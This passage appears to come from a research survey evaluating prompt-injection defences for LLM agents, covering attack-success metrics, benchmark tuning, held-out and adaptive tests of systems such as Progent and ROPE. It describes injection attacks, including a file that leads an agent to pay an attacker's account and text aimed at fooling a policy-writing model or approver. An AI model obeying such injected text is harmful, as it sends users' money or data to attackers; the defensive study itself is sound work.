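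Requests that do involve a payment need a rule about payees. The Banking rule in *NOMOS* (2026) requires that the recipient either be named by the user or appear in the account's transaction history. When the agent was asked to pay a bill from December 2023, it read a file containing an injection and tried to send $50 to the US133 account, and the rule blocked the call. Because the rule contains no account numbers, it should work equally well against an attacker with a different account. It would still allow the extra rent, since the landlord is in the history, but would block a payment to the plumber unless the user names him as the payee. If incoming payments count as history, an attacker could become an allowed recipient by sending the user one cent.

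In *ROPE* (2026), Ma, Xiao and colleagues trust values from the user, from the user's own authoritative records and from any source the user explicitly names. If the user names the plumber's invoice, this definition could allow the payment, but anyone who had altered the invoice could then choose the account. For agents that can look up payees in a trusted record, Shi and colleagues suggest that a developer write an update rule that adds each account the lookup returns to the permitted recipients, so no model has to judge outside text. This works for a company already in the record, but the plumber's account isn't there yet.

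### Tuning and the opportunity for it

Tuning to a known test means changing prompts, tool lists or generic rules while looking at the test cases, then reporting the score on those same cases. This can happen in good faith, as when a researcher sees a task fail, finds that the prompt was unclear about dates, and fixes it. The benchmark score doesn't show whether the fix also helps on other tasks. The usual precaution in machine learning is a held-out set, which developers don't look at until the system is finished. AgentDojo's user tasks, attack goals and scoring programs are all public, so developers can look at them while building a system.

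There is direct evidence that evaluation results influenced Progent's prompts. Shi and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that they use their prompts "because they work well in our evaluation". They don't say how many prompts they tried or on which cases. The full update prompt specifies that a restriction for "Jan 12th" should fix the month and day but leave the year and hour open, and that a rule for a web address should accept different paths on the site. These instructions may be repairs for AgentDojo tasks that had failed, but any agent that handles calendars and links would need something similar.

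The same prompt instructs the model to take permitted values from the "benign content" of a tool result, so the model must decide which content is benign, much as the simulated reviewer must decide which addresses are benign. Prompt writers cannot specify this in advance for attacks they have never seen.

Knowledge of the test cases also affected which ones were included. Shi and colleagues (2026) left out two Travel tasks in which the attacker tries to make the agent choose a different, legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could change it, and that even a human couldn't then tell. This is a reasonable limit on Progent's scope, and they disclose it. But the 1.0% figure doesn't cover manipulated bookings, which a user of a travel agent might care about.

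ROPE's public repository makes it easier to see what people wrote and what models wrote. It contains an audited table of sensitive tools and parameters for each suite, and the stored scopes that language models wrote for each task from the user's request. It also includes logs of runs in which one of two fixed policies replaced the model's judgement about each task, so outsiders can check how much that judgement contributes. Ma and colleagues needed to know each suite's tools to write the table, which gave them an opportunity to tune it but isn't evidence that they did. Someone can decide that the recipient of a payment is sensitive without reading any injection tasks.

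Progent's remark about its prompts shows that the evaluation guided the design, but not that the design works worse elsewhere. Stronger evidence of tuning would be a rule that names a benchmark attacker's account, a code change made after a particular case failed, or a sharp drop in performance on new cases.

Some results also give reason to doubt that tuning explains most of the reduction. In AgentDojo's original experiments, a crude tool filter already brought attack success down to 7.5%. On ASB, Shi and colleagues let the model write the policies with no generic rules, and attack success still fell from 70.3% to 7.3%. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two different policies on one enforcement engine, the information-flow policy from FIDES and a policy based on the origin of data. Attack success on AgentDojo was below 1% with both, although one of the benchmark's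 built-in defences was also switched on. If such different rules all do well, a low rate on these attacks probably doesn't require much fitting to the cases. Tuning could more easily account for the last few percentage points, on which the frameworks compete.

### What a real developer knows

Defenders of these frameworks can reply that real developers know their tools too. A bank that deploys an agent knows that `send_money` is dangerous, and Shi and colleagues describe the manual ASB policy as practical because developers control which tools the agent has. Defenders can argue that a customer would use a policy written by someone who knows the tool list, so a test that hid the tools from the policy writer would be artificial. Nobody claims that enforcement makes a bad policy good, since the guarantee is only relative to the policy.

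The reply is right about tools, and it is stronger than it first looks because these policies are allow-lists, which block whatever they don't mention. An unfamiliar attack that needs an unlisted permission still fails, even if the policy's writer didn't foresee the attacker's tool or account. This gives allow-lists an advantage over filters that must recognise hostile text to block it.

The author of a benchmark policy can see every legitimate request in advance and allow only the calls those requests need. A developer knows much less about next month's requests. If a bank's list of allowed payees blocks a payment to a customer's plumber, the bank has to loosen the list or frustrate the customer, and each loosening permits more calls that an attacker might use. The benchmark policy may therefore be tighter than any that a company could keep in use, so its 0% attack success rate may be out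 of reach in practice even though the enforcement is sound.

### A held-out test

An experiment that fixed the policy before anyone wrote the test cases could measure how much this matters. It might go as follows:

1. The defence's authors publish and freeze their code, prompts, generic rules, approver settings and model snapshot.
2. A separate team writes new user tasks and new injection tasks for the existing suites, without seeing the policies.
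3. The separate team also builds a new suite. The defence's authors receive only its tool documentation, as a real developer would, and freeze any hand-written rules before they see a task.
4. Both teams run every combination of old and new tasks, with and without the defence, and publish ASR and both utility measures for each.

The four combinations matter because new attacks and new user tasks can cause different failures. If old attacks work on new user tasks, the model is probably writing loose policies for unfamiliar requests. If new attacks work on old user tasks, the permissions those tasks need already contained a gap. The undefended runs show whether the new attacks are stronger or weaker than the old ones.

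The new injection tasks should cover many different attack goals. If 60 independently written goals all failed, probably no more than about 5% of all such goals would work. With AgentDojo's 35 goals, that limit is about 8%.

Manual approval needs a separate test with real people who see only what a user would see. The experimenters should include both malicious proposals and ones the task requires, and report how often people accept the malicious ones and refuse the necessary ones. That would replace the assumption behind Progent's 0% with a measurement.

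An easier check for Progent is already possible: running the unchanged April system on the 320 Workspace cases that AgentDojo has since added. This would show whether its attack-success rate holds for goals outside its published results. It would be a weaker test than one using a fresh set, because these goals are public, and it would cover only email, calendars and files. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that shared evaluation frameworks keep expanding, and each expansion allows the same kind of check on defences that are already frozen.

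Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on three AgentDojo suites and on three from a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which cover GitHub, shopping and daily life. They report an ASR of 1.6% to 2.6% across four agent models on open-ended suites. This is evidence that the method works beyond AgentDojo, but it is not a held-out test of the policy, because the audited table also has entries for AgentDyn's suites. The stored scopes are fixed and public, however, so anyone could run a held-out test by writing new injection tasks for the six suites and running them against ROPE without changing any rules.

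## How attack success is counted

A held-out test would give a fairer ASR, but the figure would still mix the quality of the policy with the behaviour of the model. An attack on a defended agent succeeds only if the model attempts the attacker's call, the policy permits the call, and the call then achieves the attacker's goal. As shares of cases:

ASR = a × p × g

- a = cases in which the model attempts the attacker's call ÷ all security cases
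- p = cases in which the policy permits the call ÷ cases with an attempt
- g = cases in which the attacker reaches his goal ÷ cases with a permitted call

When a goal needs several calls, or an agent tries again after a refusal, a and p refer to the whole set of calls that would reach the goal.

Of the three factors, only p describes the policy. Without a defence, every call goes through, so p is 1 and ASR is a × g. Dividing the defended ASR by the undefended ASR gives p, as long as the defence doesn't change how often the model attempts attacks or how often permitted calls work.

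### One policy, different models

The table below uses invented numbers to compare a strict and a loose policy over 1,000 cases. The strict policy permits 10% of the attacker's calls, the loose policy permits 50%, and 80% of permitted calls reach the goal. The compliant model attempts 50% of the attacks and the resistant model attempts 5%.

| Model | Policy | Attempted | Permitted | Goal reached | ASR |
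|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | 500 | 500 | 400 | 40% |
| Compliant | Strict | 500 | 50 | 40 | 4% |
| Resistant | None | 50 | 50 | 40 | 4% |
| Resistant | Strict | 50 | 5 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Resistant | Loose | 50 | 25 | 20 | 2% |

The strict policy blocks nine calls in ten with both models, but its ASR is 4% with one and 0.4% with the other, which is more resistant. The loose policy has an ASR of 2% with the resistant model, so a reader comparing this with the strict policy's 4% from another paper would pick the worse policy.

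Published figures for InjecAgent suggest that real models can produce gaps this large. Muruaga tested a policy on that benchmark without running a model, by taking each attacker's call as given and checking whether the policy admitted it. The policy admitted none of the 544 data-theft attacks but 60.4% of the 510 direct-harm attacks, most of which need only one action that the session already allows. Over all 1,054 cases, the rate was 29.2%. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports how often undefended models carried out the same attacks in the benchmark's base setting. Multiplying the two sets of figures, separately for harm and theft, gives a rough idea of what a test with a live model would have found:

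| Model | Direct harm, undefended | Data theft, undefended | All cases, with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 12.3% | about 1% (estimate) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.1% | 81.0% | about 16% (estimate) |
| None, every call attempted | 100% | 100% | 29.2% (measured) |

The estimates assume that the policy would admit the same share of the harmful calls a model chooses to make as of all harmful calls. If that is roughly right, a paper that tested this policy with GPT-4o could have reported an ASR of 1%, about the same as Progent's headline figure, even though the policy lets through most direct-harm attacks. The measured 29.2% is also higher than the 8.3% for undefended GPT-4o, so a reader who compared the two would conclude that the policy made the agent less safe.

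### What 6.8% and 0.5% measure

When Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, ASR fell from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent and from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o wrote the policies in both experiments. The defended rate is lower with Claude, but the estimate of p is higher, at about 7% (0.5 ÷ 6.8) compared with 2.5% (1.0 ÷ 39.9) for GPT-4o.

One possible explanation is that an injection that persuades a careful model tends to look like part of the user's task, which makes a policy more likely to permit the call too. The difference could also be due to chance. All these rates correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 589, the original 629 minus the 40 that Shi and colleagues left out. The 0.5% doesn't correspond to any whole number out of 909, the equivalent total for the later version, so the 2026 experiments probably used the original cases. If so,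 Progent cut successful attacks from 40 to 3 with Claude and from 235 to 6 with GPT-4o. If the cases were independent, the 95% intervals for p would be about 2% to 20% for Claude and about 1% to 5.5% for GPT-4o, so we can't tell from these data whether the policy really did worse with Claude.

Only about 40 of the benchmark's 589 cases tested the policy. In the other 549 or so, the attack failed against undefended Claude, so a defence that did nothing would have had the same result. The 0.5% is a fair estimate of how often this model and policy together fail against this attack, but it is mostly due to Claude's resistance. A company that kept the policy but switched to a cheaper model could not expect the same rate.

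A low undefended ASR doesn't always come from resistance, either. In Debenedetti and colleagues' original tests, the attack succeeded against Command-R+, an open-weight model from Cohere, in 0.95% of cases, but the model also completed only 25% of user tasks. Weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when they follow the injection, so Command-R+'s low ASR may well come from a low g. Claude 3 Opus had an ASR of 11.3% and completed 67% of user tasks, which points more towards a low a. The distinction matters for upgrades because a more competent successor to a weak model may follow the same injections and succeed.

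### Issuing the attacker's call directly

You can avoid most of this dependence on the model by forcing an attempt in every case. Each AgentDojo injection task comes with a "ground truth", a list of the tool calls that would carry it out. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga takes the attacker's call from this list and inserts it after the agent's first legitimate call. This method, called ground-truth attack injection, fixes a at 1, whatever the model (Claude Haiku 4.5) would have chosen. Muruaga ran 609 cases this way, once with the policy and once without.

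The undefended ASR is about 80% (roughly 488 successes in 609 cases, calculated from the published percentages), even though nothing blocks the call. The missing 20% is a shortfall in g, because AgentDojo's checker tests the state of the whole task and not just whether the call ran. A call inserted after the first step can come too early, for example before the agent has read the data the attacker wants to steal.

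The extreme case is an attack that tries to remove a user from Slack. It never succeeded even without a defence, so its 0% success rate with the policy is no evidence that the policy works. Muruaga's average for destructive attacks, which fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, still includes those 21 cases. In Workspace alone, where the attacks could work, the rate fell from 48.8% to 5.0%. The relative reduction is about the same, but including the Slack cases makes both pooled rates too low.

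With the policy on, 18 attacks succeeded. Dividing 18 by the 488 attacks that would have worked without the policy gives a p of about 3.7%. Unlike the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4, this one is based on hundreds of such attacks.

Forcing the attempt also makes policy mistakes easier to see. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair of actions from the InjecAgent policy, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. If GPT-4o had chosen whether to follow the injection, the same mistake would have raised the rate to about 5%, which a reader might attribute to a few odd cases.

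The method tests only one prewritten way of reaching each goal, but a hijacked model could try another tool after a refusal. Muruaga acknowledges that it doesn't represent attackers who adapt to refusals or mix their calls with legitimate ones over many turns. The method also excludes injection tasks that have no prewritten call, which reduced the 949 available cases to 609. Workspace lost 320 cases, equivalent to eight of its 14 attacker goals. AgentDojo also gained eight mass-exfiltration goals after 2024. If those are the missing goals, the policy's 0% for data theft in Workspace doesn't cover mass exfiltration.

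Someone deploying an agent also needs an estimate of a, and published estimates vary widely. Muruaga cites two tests of frontier models. In the Gray Swan IPI Arena, with 272,000 attacks on 13 models, success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. On the TRAP benchmark, six models had rates from 13% to 43%. If a policy with a p of 3.7% stopped these attacks as often as it stopped AgentDojo's, it would reduce the highest Arena rate to about 0.3% and the highest TRAP rate to about 1.6%. I wouldn't use either figure as a forecast, because these attacks have different goals from AgentDojo's.

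### Cases left out and a score corrected by hand

Changing the test cases or the checker can also change ASR, even if the agent and the policy stay the same. Shi and colleagues made two such changes to AgentDojo in 2026, and they justified one better than the other.

The two Travel tasks about hotel choice were left out partly because of scope, since the user wants a hotel booked and the policy has to permit a booking. The exclusion applies to every experiment, so the defended and undefended runs still cover the same cases. But it removes the kind of case in which p is likely to be close to 1, so an average over the remaining cases will make the policy look stricter than it is for a travel agent's full range of work.

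Their other reason, that an attacker could just change the hotel information, applies to a hotel that edits its own listing but not to someone who can only post a review. A reviewer can't change the price or the star rating, but can write an instruction for the agent to book a particular hotel. Debenedetti and colleagues described a similar attack in 2024, in which a hotel listing contains an instruction to always select that hotel, and said that even strict isolation of the agent's tools would not stop it. The exclusion is defensible as a description of Progent's purpose, but much less so as a claim about which attacks will happen.

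If six attacks succeeded in the 589 remaining cases and all 40 excluded attacks had succeeded too, the headline ASR would be 46 in 629, or 7.3%. This upper bound is far too pessimistic, given that only eight attacks got past Progent in the whole Travel suite in April 2025.

The second change concerns a Slack injection task. AgentDojo's checker for that task counts an attack as successful if the attacker's tool call appears in the record of the run. Progent leaves blocked calls in the record, next to the refusal message, so the checker counts blocked attacks as successful. Shi and colleagues read all the results for this task and corrected them by hand.

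Here the reason is sound, because a refused call achieves nothing for the attacker. Of the three factors, the checker was measuring a and reporting it as ASR. The correction could also be large. The task appears in 21 cases, so if the agent attempted the call in all of them, the correction lowered ASR by up to 3.6 percentage points, more than three times the headline rate.

The reason for correcting the scores is stronger than the method used. The people who corrected them had built the defence and knew which runs used it. A small change to the checker, making it ignore calls that return a refusal, would achieve the same correction in a way others could inspect and reuse. Without that change, papers on rule enforcement will differ by up to 21 cases depending on whether their authors noticed the fault. The fault also puts rule enforcement at a disadvantage against sanitizers, which leave no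 attempted call for the checker to find.

The record that misled the checker also shows which attacks the model attempted and which calls the policy refused, so Shi and colleagues could publish a and p separately for every suite without rerunning anything.

### ASB's forced tools

On ASB, the problem is in the undefended baseline. For each user request, the agent splits the work into two sub-tasks and selects tools for each. ASB then adds the attacker's tool to the selection, even if the agent did not choose it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of the test, because an indirect injection is meant to work by influencing the agent's choices, and ASB makes one of those choices for the agent.

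They reran the benchmark without the forced addition. The attacker's tools were still available in the full set, but the agent had to select them itself. Their summary reports that the ASR for undefended GPT-4o fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. The first figure seems to be a slip, because their detailed results list 73.58% for GPT-4o with a delimiter defence and 67.50% with none. With either starting figure, about six-sevenths of the apparent vulnerability disappeared.

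This doesn't happen with every model:

| Agent model, no defence | ASR with forced tools | ASR with free selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.50% | 9.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.58% | 52.92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.92% | 10.75% |

Llama's result is probably due to behavior that Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe: the model tends to call every available tool at every step. Such an agent will call the attacker's tool with little prompting, so forcing the tool into its selection adds little.

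Shi and colleagues' undefended ASB rate of 70.3% is also for GPT-4o and is close to the rate with forced tools, so it is a poor estimate of how exposed an ordinary GPT-4o agent is to injected text. If the baseline were 9.25% and Progent stopped the same share of attacks, ASR would fall by about nine percentage points, to about 0.5%, compared with the published reduction of 66 points.

The defended rate of 3.9% is more reliable. Forcing the attacker's tool into the selection raises a, much as ground-truth attack injection does, so the policy has to refuse many more calls than it would in a natural run. This is useful for testing a policy, but ASB's tools take no arguments, so it can only test rules about which tools an agent may use. The result therefore doesn't reflect Progent's ability to allow payments to one account and block them to another, which sets it apart from a plain tool filter.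 ASB also fixes g at 1 by counting any use of an attacker's tool as a success. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some of these tools do nothing harmful, and they blame this for most of the 16.33% ASR that remained with their own sanitizer.

### What a zero rules out

Several of these frameworks report an ASR of 0%, and how much that is worth depends on the number of cases behind it. Suppose the true success rate is q and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n cases is then (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

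q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

When no attack succeeds in a trial, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is the rate above which at least one attack would have succeeded more than 95% of the time. This bound is about 0.5% for 629 cases, as mentioned earlier, and about 14% for the 20 cases in the aiAuthZ trial on Banking. A defence that failed one time in eight could still have had a perfect score in that trial.

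AgentDojo's cases aren't independent, though, because the original 629 cases share 27 injection tasks. A rule that blocks an attacker's goal during one user task will often block it during others, so blocking the same goal a sixteenth time adds much less information than blocking it the first time.

Both kinds of test show this clustering. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, one Travel attack task failed every time. It required the model to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information, and the model often did only one of the two. AgentDojo scores that as a failed attack, even if the model leaked the data. In Muruaga's experiment, all 18 attacks that got past the policy used one of three tools.

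How much the clustering matters depends on the question. Someone who only wants to know how the agent would do on another run of the same 629 cases can treat the bound of 0.5% as a reasonable guide. Someone who wants to know about attacker goals that aren't in the benchmark has a sample of 27 goals, not 629. The table gives the bound for a perfect score under both assumptions:

| Suite | Cases | Goals | Bound if every case is independent | Bound if only goals are independent |
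|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 240 | 6 | 1.2% | 39% |
| Slack | 105 | 5 | 2.8% | 45% |
| Travel | 140 | 7 | 2.1% | 35% |
| Banking | 144 | 9 | 2.1% | 28% |
| All | 629 | 27 | 0.5% | 10.5% |

The last column gives the most pessimistic bound, which assumes that all cases with the same goal have the same outcome. The usual correction for clustered data gives a bound between that one and the bound for fully independent cases. It divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of cases per goal (about 23 here) and ρ is the correlation between cases that share a goal. With a ρ of 0.1, the 629 cases count as about 195 independent ones and the bound is 1.5%. With a ρ of 0.5, they count as about 52 and the bound is 5.6%. ρ can't be estimated from a run with no successes, because every case has the same outcome. All of these bounds also assume that the benchmark's goals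 are a random sample of attackers' goals, which they are not.

A margin of error printed next to a zero can make the result look more certain than it is. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report the sanitizer's ASR on AgentDojo as 0.00 ± 0.00. The margin measures the spread between repeated runs, so it is zero when every run scores zero. Repeating a run tests whether the model behaves consistently, but it doesn't add new goals. Their results by suite give 0.06% for Workspace, which matches one success in three runs of 560 cases. The zero in the main table is therefore rounded, though one success in 1,680 attempts is still an excellent result against this attack.

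### Weak suites behind a good average

In Muruaga's experiment, the attack success rate with the policy on depends on which cases are counted. It is 3.0% over all 609 cases, 12.1% for attacks that manipulate data, such as changing a scheduled payment, and 30.0% (12 of 40) for manipulation attacks in Workspace. All 12 successful attacks in Workspace used the tool that creates calendar events. The policy sorts tools into broad classes, so when the user's own task involves writing something, it can't distinguish the attacker's calendar entry from the work the user asked for.

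The overall average of 3.0% hides this weakness because only six attacks succeeded in the other 569 cases. A company that deploys a scheduling assistant should use the 30% figure instead, although one whose email agent has no calendar access could reasonably ignore it.

The averaging method can hide almost as much. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' detailed results, attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeeded in 60.6% of Slack cases and 11.6% of Workspace cases. Their overall figure of 34.2% is the unweighted mean of the four suites. Weighting the suites by their number of cases gives 23.3%. Their main table instead reports 57.7%, the highest of the baselines compared earlier.

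Publishing the number of successes for each injection task would remove most of these ambiguities. Debenedetti and colleagues did this for undefended GPT-4o in 2024. If the same counts were published for a defended agent, readers could drop the tasks they consider unrealistic, add back those excluded from the published results, and weight the rest by what their own agent does.

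## Tests with attackers who know the defence

Nearly all the attack success rates compared so far come from injections that somebody wrote without regard to the defence. A real attacker can read the paper that describes the defence, watch an injection fail and change it. Adaptive attacks imitate this to very different degrees, depending on four properties of the attacker:

- Knowledge: what he has learnt about the defence, from nothing to its code, prompts and current policy.
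- Access: what he can touch, from one email the agent will read to the weights of the model.
- Feedback: what he sees after an attempt, from nothing to the agent's reasoning and the defence's internal scores.
- Budget: how many attempts and how much computing he can afford.

A large budget alone doesn't make a test adaptive. In one experiment from *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers optimised injections against an undefended model, then ran them on the same model with defences switched on. They call this setting non-adaptive because the attacker didn't adjust the injections to the defences.

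Trying several fixed templates and counting the best one, as *Render Before Reading* does with seven, is a weak form of adaptation because the attacker doesn't use the result of one attempt to improve the next. It is especially weak against rule enforcement. If all seven templates request the same tool call and the policy is fixed, the policy will either allow the call every time or block it every time, so the extra templates only give the model more chances to attempt it.

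Against a model without such a policy, repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent under an adaptive attack, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. The slower growth suggests that some cases would withstand any number of attempts. Still, an ASR measured with one attempt per case is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

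### What injected text can change

Suppose the policy for a case is fixed before the agent reads any outside text. As shown earlier, no injection can succeed if A(P), the allowed calls, and G, the calls that count as a successful attack, don't overlap. If they do, the outcome depends on whether the text gets the model to make one of the shared calls. For any injected text x, then:

ASR(x) ≤ share of cases in which A(P) ∩ G ≠ ∅

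(When a goal takes several calls, the policy has to allow all of them.)

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the policy leaves a harmful route open in eight. A static attack might succeed in two of those eight, because in the other six the model ignores the injection or fails to carry it out. The best possible attacker, with unlimited attempts and full knowledge of the policy, could succeed in at most those eight. Of the three factors in the previous section, injected text can push the share of attempted attacks towards 1, but it cannot make a fixed policy permit more.

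When updates are switched off, Progent's policy is fixed, so an attack can succeed only where the policy allows the attacker's goal. Counting those cases would give the maximum attack success rate without running any attack. The 2.5% reported on AgentDojo in the 2026 version was measured with one static attack, and the maximum may well be higher.

The ceiling also holds if Progent denies every widening automatically. Shi and colleagues report that this setting had the lowest ASR of the automatic settings. When widenings can take effect, there is no such ceiling, and the attacker has two new targets, the model that revises the policy and the approver. If the approver accepts everything, only the model matters of these two.

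A third route, open under every setting, is to get the agent to make harmful calls that the policy already allows. The landlord in the earlier Banking example does this by asking for an extra month's rent.

### Progent's own adaptive tests

Shi and colleagues ran adaptive attacks in both versions of their paper. In the April 2025 version, these attacks raised the average ASR on AgentDojo from 2.2% to 4.0%. The increase was larger in some suites. One attack raised the ASR in Banking from 2.8% to 12.5% (from four to 18 successful attacks out of 144), and another raised it in Travel from 5.7% to 10.0% (from eight to 14 out of 140).

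The Banking increase is too large to be due to chance if the cases are independent, while the Travel increase could be due to chance. But Banking has only nine attacker goals, each paired with 16 user tasks, so all 14 extra successes could come from one goal.

An attacker can use different text in different settings. If he picked the better attack for Banking and for Travel, and did no better than the static attack in Slack and Workspace, he would succeed in at least 34 of the 629 cases, or 5.4%. That is well below the undefended agent's 41.2%, but about two and a half times the headline rate.

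The 2026 version uses three attacks, not all the same as before, and applies all policy updates without review. The first attack addresses the model that revises the policy and tries to get it to allow every tool. The second requests only the permissions needed for the attacker's goal. The third is AgentVigil, an automated attacker that searches for injections by trial and error. Four of Progent's authors also worked on AgentVigil, so some of its designers knew the defence thoroughly.

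Shi and colleagues conclude that these attacks increase ASR only marginally. Narisetty and colleagues put the resulting rates at roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. If the upper figure is an average over the same cases as the 1.0% headline, it means about 25 successful attacks instead of six. "Marginal" is a fair description of the increase in percentage points, or compared with the undefended rate of 39.9%, but a fourfold increase in successful attacks would matter to a company that expects attackers to read the paper.

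The experiment also lacks a control, because Shi and colleagues ran the three attacks with Progent enabled but not on the undefended agent. An attack that uses its text to influence the policy may be worse at getting the agent to attempt the attacker's task. A low ASR could therefore mean either that the policy blocked the task or that the agent seldom attempted it.

### A rerun with a small open model

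Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test independently. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and as the policy writer, and allowed policy updates to widen permissions. Their attacker knows that a model revises Progent's policy and aims his text at that model as well as at the agent. They ran the first eight user tasks of three AgentDojo suites against all the attacker goals in each, three times over:

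| Suite | Cases per run | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 72 | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 40 | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 48 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of the three suites | – | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the average ASR to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise meant for the policy writer also made the injection less forceful towards the agent, so the agent followed it less often. That would explain the drop in Slack. But they also didn't run the adaptive attack without Progent, so their explanation remains a guess.

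Across the three runs, the percentages correspond to 17 successes in 480 standard attacks and 13 in 480 adaptive attacks. In Banking, however, the adaptive attack succeeded eight times and the standard attack four. Narisetty and colleagues describe this increase as within one standard deviation. At 1.8 points, it is larger than either standard deviation (0.7 and 1.3), but four extra successes are too few to establish a real difference.

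The zero attack-success rates in Workspace don't measure Progent's effect, because the attack also failed there without Progent. In one traced run, the model read the injection and went on answering the user's question. When asked directly to carry out the six Workspace goals, the model completed only three.

They list many limits. The agent was weak, the sample was small, and they tested only one defence against one hand-made attack. They left out Travel because the model got stuck in very long loops. They did not test an attack that exploits access to the model's weights, or one that uses only calls the policy already allows. Their policy writer was much weaker than the GPT-4o that Shi and colleagues used. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and they say the result is consistent with rule enforcement being a harder target but does not prove it. They also work for a company that builds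 its security products on this kind of defence.

The protocol in the same paper calls for optimised attacks on the deployed defence, false claims about where data came from, attempts to mislead a human approver, and attempts to leak information through side channels. The experiment covered none of these in full. It is a useful check that Progent doesn't collapse under the first attack that takes its design into account, though Shi and colleagues' tests had already made that likely.

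### The defences that adaptive attackers broke

These rates look very good compared with the results for defences that work inside the model or next to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported ASRs near zero. According to Narisetty and colleagues, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The success rate was over 95% against Spotlighting, the delimiter defence described earlier, and against a defence that repeats the user's request after each tool result. Human testers reached a success rate of 100%.

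Qiusi Zhan, who led the work on InjecAgent, had published a similar result with colleagues in March 2025. Using attacks that require access to the model's weights, they broke eight defences, with attack success rates above 50% against each. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both studies and points out what they left untested. The eight defences were mainly prompts and filters. The 12 in the other study used prompting, training or filtering, and none of those 12 constrained the agent's actions from outside the model.

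Neither study therefore measured the security of rule enforcement, and their results can be read in two ways. Narisetty and colleagues stress that static benchmarks misled researchers into trusting these defences, and that most evidence for rule enforcement comes from the same benchmarks. The other reading is that rule enforcement may resist these attacks better, because rewording an injection can get it past a filter but doesn't change a fixed policy.

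The three-factor breakdown lets you roughly test the second reading. Suppose an adaptive attacker can get any model to attempt any attack. This is close to what Nasr and colleagues found, and Muruaga simulated it by inserting the attacker's calls directly. With the policy and attack goals he tested, 3.0% of attacks got through over 609 cases, far below 90%, even though the attacker had total control over the agent.

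The low rates reported for resistant models are less reliable against such attackers. Shi and colleagues report an ASR of 4.8% for Meta-SecAlign-70B without a defence and 0.3% with Progent, so about 6% of the attacks that would have worked still did. Nasr and colleagues reached an ASR of 96% against MetaSecAlign, apparently the same line of models. If Progent let through 6% of those attacks too, ASR would be about 6%, or 20 times the published figure. This is a rough estimate, since the 0.3% represents only about two successful attacks and the two teams used different set-ups. But it shows how much the combined ASR of a model and a policy can rise when the attacker improves, even if the policy still blocks the same share of attacks.

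The results apply most directly to the parts of a framework that are language models. Progent's policy writer reads tool results and must rely only on their "benign content", a kind of judgement that Nasr and colleagues' attackers learnt to defeat. DRIFT uses one model to look for hostile text and another to check the agent's actions. If an attacker could mislead Progent's policy writer 90% of the time and the approver accepted everything, the solver would classify each widening correctly and the attack would still succeed. The hand-made attacks on Progent didn't come close to that rate. The most important open question for the automatic version of Progent is whether an optimised attack on the policy writer would.

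### What AutoDojo found

AutoDojo is the tool that raised the ASR against the PIGuard filter from 0% to 28%, a result mentioned earlier. Its attacker knows less than those in the Progent tests, because he knows the general families of defence but not which one is installed. A language model revises the injection over six rounds, and the only feedback it gets after each round is how often each version succeeded.

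Ma and colleagues tested four system-level defences in this way, along with filters and prompts, on the 389 cases in Banking, Slack and Travel. They left out Workspace because its long documents overwhelmed the agents. Each cell of the table gives the ASR under the static attack, then under AutoDojo:

| Agent model | No defence | PIGuard | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% / 52.4% | 0% / 28.0% | 8.2% / 7.7% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 0% / 0% |
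| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% / 8.7% | 0% / 5.1% | 1.8% / 1.5% | 0.3% / 1.0% | 1.8% / 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.4% / 34.7% | 0% / 4.6% | 1.5% / 3.6% | 3.9% / 9.0% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% / 16.5% | 0% / 10.5% | 2.8% / 4.6% | 1.3% / 2.8% | 0.8% / 0.5% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.3% / 1.8% | 0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.5% | 0.3% / 1.5% | 0.3% / 0.5% |

In a static test with GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard ranks level with CaMeL and well ahead of Progent, but under AutoDojo it is by far the worst of the four defences. Two researchers worked on both AutoDojo and PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make PIGuard look bad.

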